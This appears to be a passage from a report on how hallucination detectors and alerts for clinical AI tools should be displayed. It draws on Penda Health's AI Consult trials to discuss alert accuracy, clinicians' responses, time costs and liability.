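The colours distinguished better decisions from worse ones in every category except tests. But the raters found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended green, so a clinician who took green as proof of good treatment would often have been wrong. Errors were also common enough that it was fairly easy for a red alert to be correct. The study's figures imply treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, far above the 5% assumed for the example detector.

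A later randomised trial tested whether the tool improved patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, analysed 9,347 patients seen by 103 clinicians, who had no added incentives to use the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds ratio favoured the tool at 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial therefore did not establish a benefit for patients, although a modest one remains possible. Expert reviewers did find better notes and more appropriate treatment plans in the AI group.

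The trial also examined responses to 1,000 red alerts, 92% of which experts judged mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. They rejected these alerts outright far less often than drug-allergy alerts. This fits the idea that clinicians respond better to accurate alerts, though the two kinds of alert also differed in content and display.

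The experts judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. These must include at least half of the cases where the clinician followed part of the advice. A record that a doctor acknowledged a flag, or even changed something afterwards, does not prove that the doctor corrected the error.

### Choosing a display

The Nairobi experience favours automatic checks with few interruptions. An earlier version of AI Consult gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits. With the automatic version, Penda found that setting the threshold for red alerts too low quickly produced too many, which clinicians might start to ignore. Penda did not randomly compare pop-ups with passive marks, so its study cannot show how much the interruptions themselves contributed. A cautious design for a hallucination detector would interrupt only when an answer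 is both likely to be wrong and dangerous, as with a doubtful methotrexate schedule. Other flags could appear beside the text.

When Penda tried sending alerts as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, clinicians had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. A flag should therefore appear with the model's answer, before the clinician acts on it.

Marking a span tells the doctor where to look, but the experiment with shaded words suggests that it can also make the rest of the answer look safer. A highlight on "day" would be more useful with an instruction such as "Check how often the patient should take this" and a link that opens the drug label at the relevant line, since a busy doctor may not search a long document. Checking should be easy because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an algorithm when its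 output is harder to verify.

None of these studies directly compared numbers with categories. Categories have a practical advantage because each can come with a defined action, as Penda's colours do. A doctor may read a score of 73% as a probability, which the raw scores of medical probes don't justify. A hospital could instead use two or three categories and tell staff what share of the flags in each was correct in its own silent trial.

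Designers also need to decide what clinicians see when an answer is not flagged. Penda added the green tick because, without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. A detector may also need to show that it has finished, but "check complete" would be safer than a tick or "low risk", which suggest that the answer is correct.

Withholding a doubtful answer has a clear advantage over a warning because the doctor never sees the wrong dose and cannot be swayed by it. The mammogram experiment shows how strong that influence can be, although it did not test warnings. Jackson and colleagues' review includes a study of suppressing AI advice to reduce automation bias, but they cite it mainly for how experience affected clinicians' responses. Because withholding also hides correct answers, it makes most sense for doses and other content that the system can replace with an entry from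 a drug reference.

A trial could settle several of these questions by randomly assigning clinicians to work with no detector, with warnings on flagged answers, or with flagged answers withheld. All three groups should use the same model, and the detection threshold should be the same throughout. The trial should count the wrong answers clinicians act on, including unflagged ones, and the correct answers they reject.

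### Time and liability

In the study by Korom and colleagues, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with alerts and 13.0 without. For a clinician who sees 30 patients a day, that difference would add about 100 minutes to the day. Visits with few checks took about as long in both groups, and the gap widened as the number of checks rose, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra time responding to the alerts. In the later trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. That trial did not add incentives to follow the alerts, so clinicians may have spent less time on them.

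Time pressure makes clinicians more likely to ignore flags and miss errors. One explanation of alert fatigue is that clinicians have too much information and too little time to deal with it. If so, clinicians in a busy clinic will ignore more flags than those in a quiet one, even if the flags are equally accurate. Jackson and colleagues also describe a study in which time limits worsened clinicians' diagnoses when they worked alone. With AI support, they relied on the system enough to make up the loss. This reliance helps when the system is right, but hurried doctors may depend most on unflagged answers because they have the least time to check them. Tests without time pressure could miss both problems.

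The studies described here did not test whether concern about legal liability changes how clinicians respond to flags. Such concern plausibly could, because a stored flag would show that the doctor was warned before prescribing "once a day". Some doctors might check more carefully, while others might reject correct answers to protect themselves. A hospital should decide before launch who must respond to a flag, what counts as an adequate check, and how a doctor can record a reason for overriding it.
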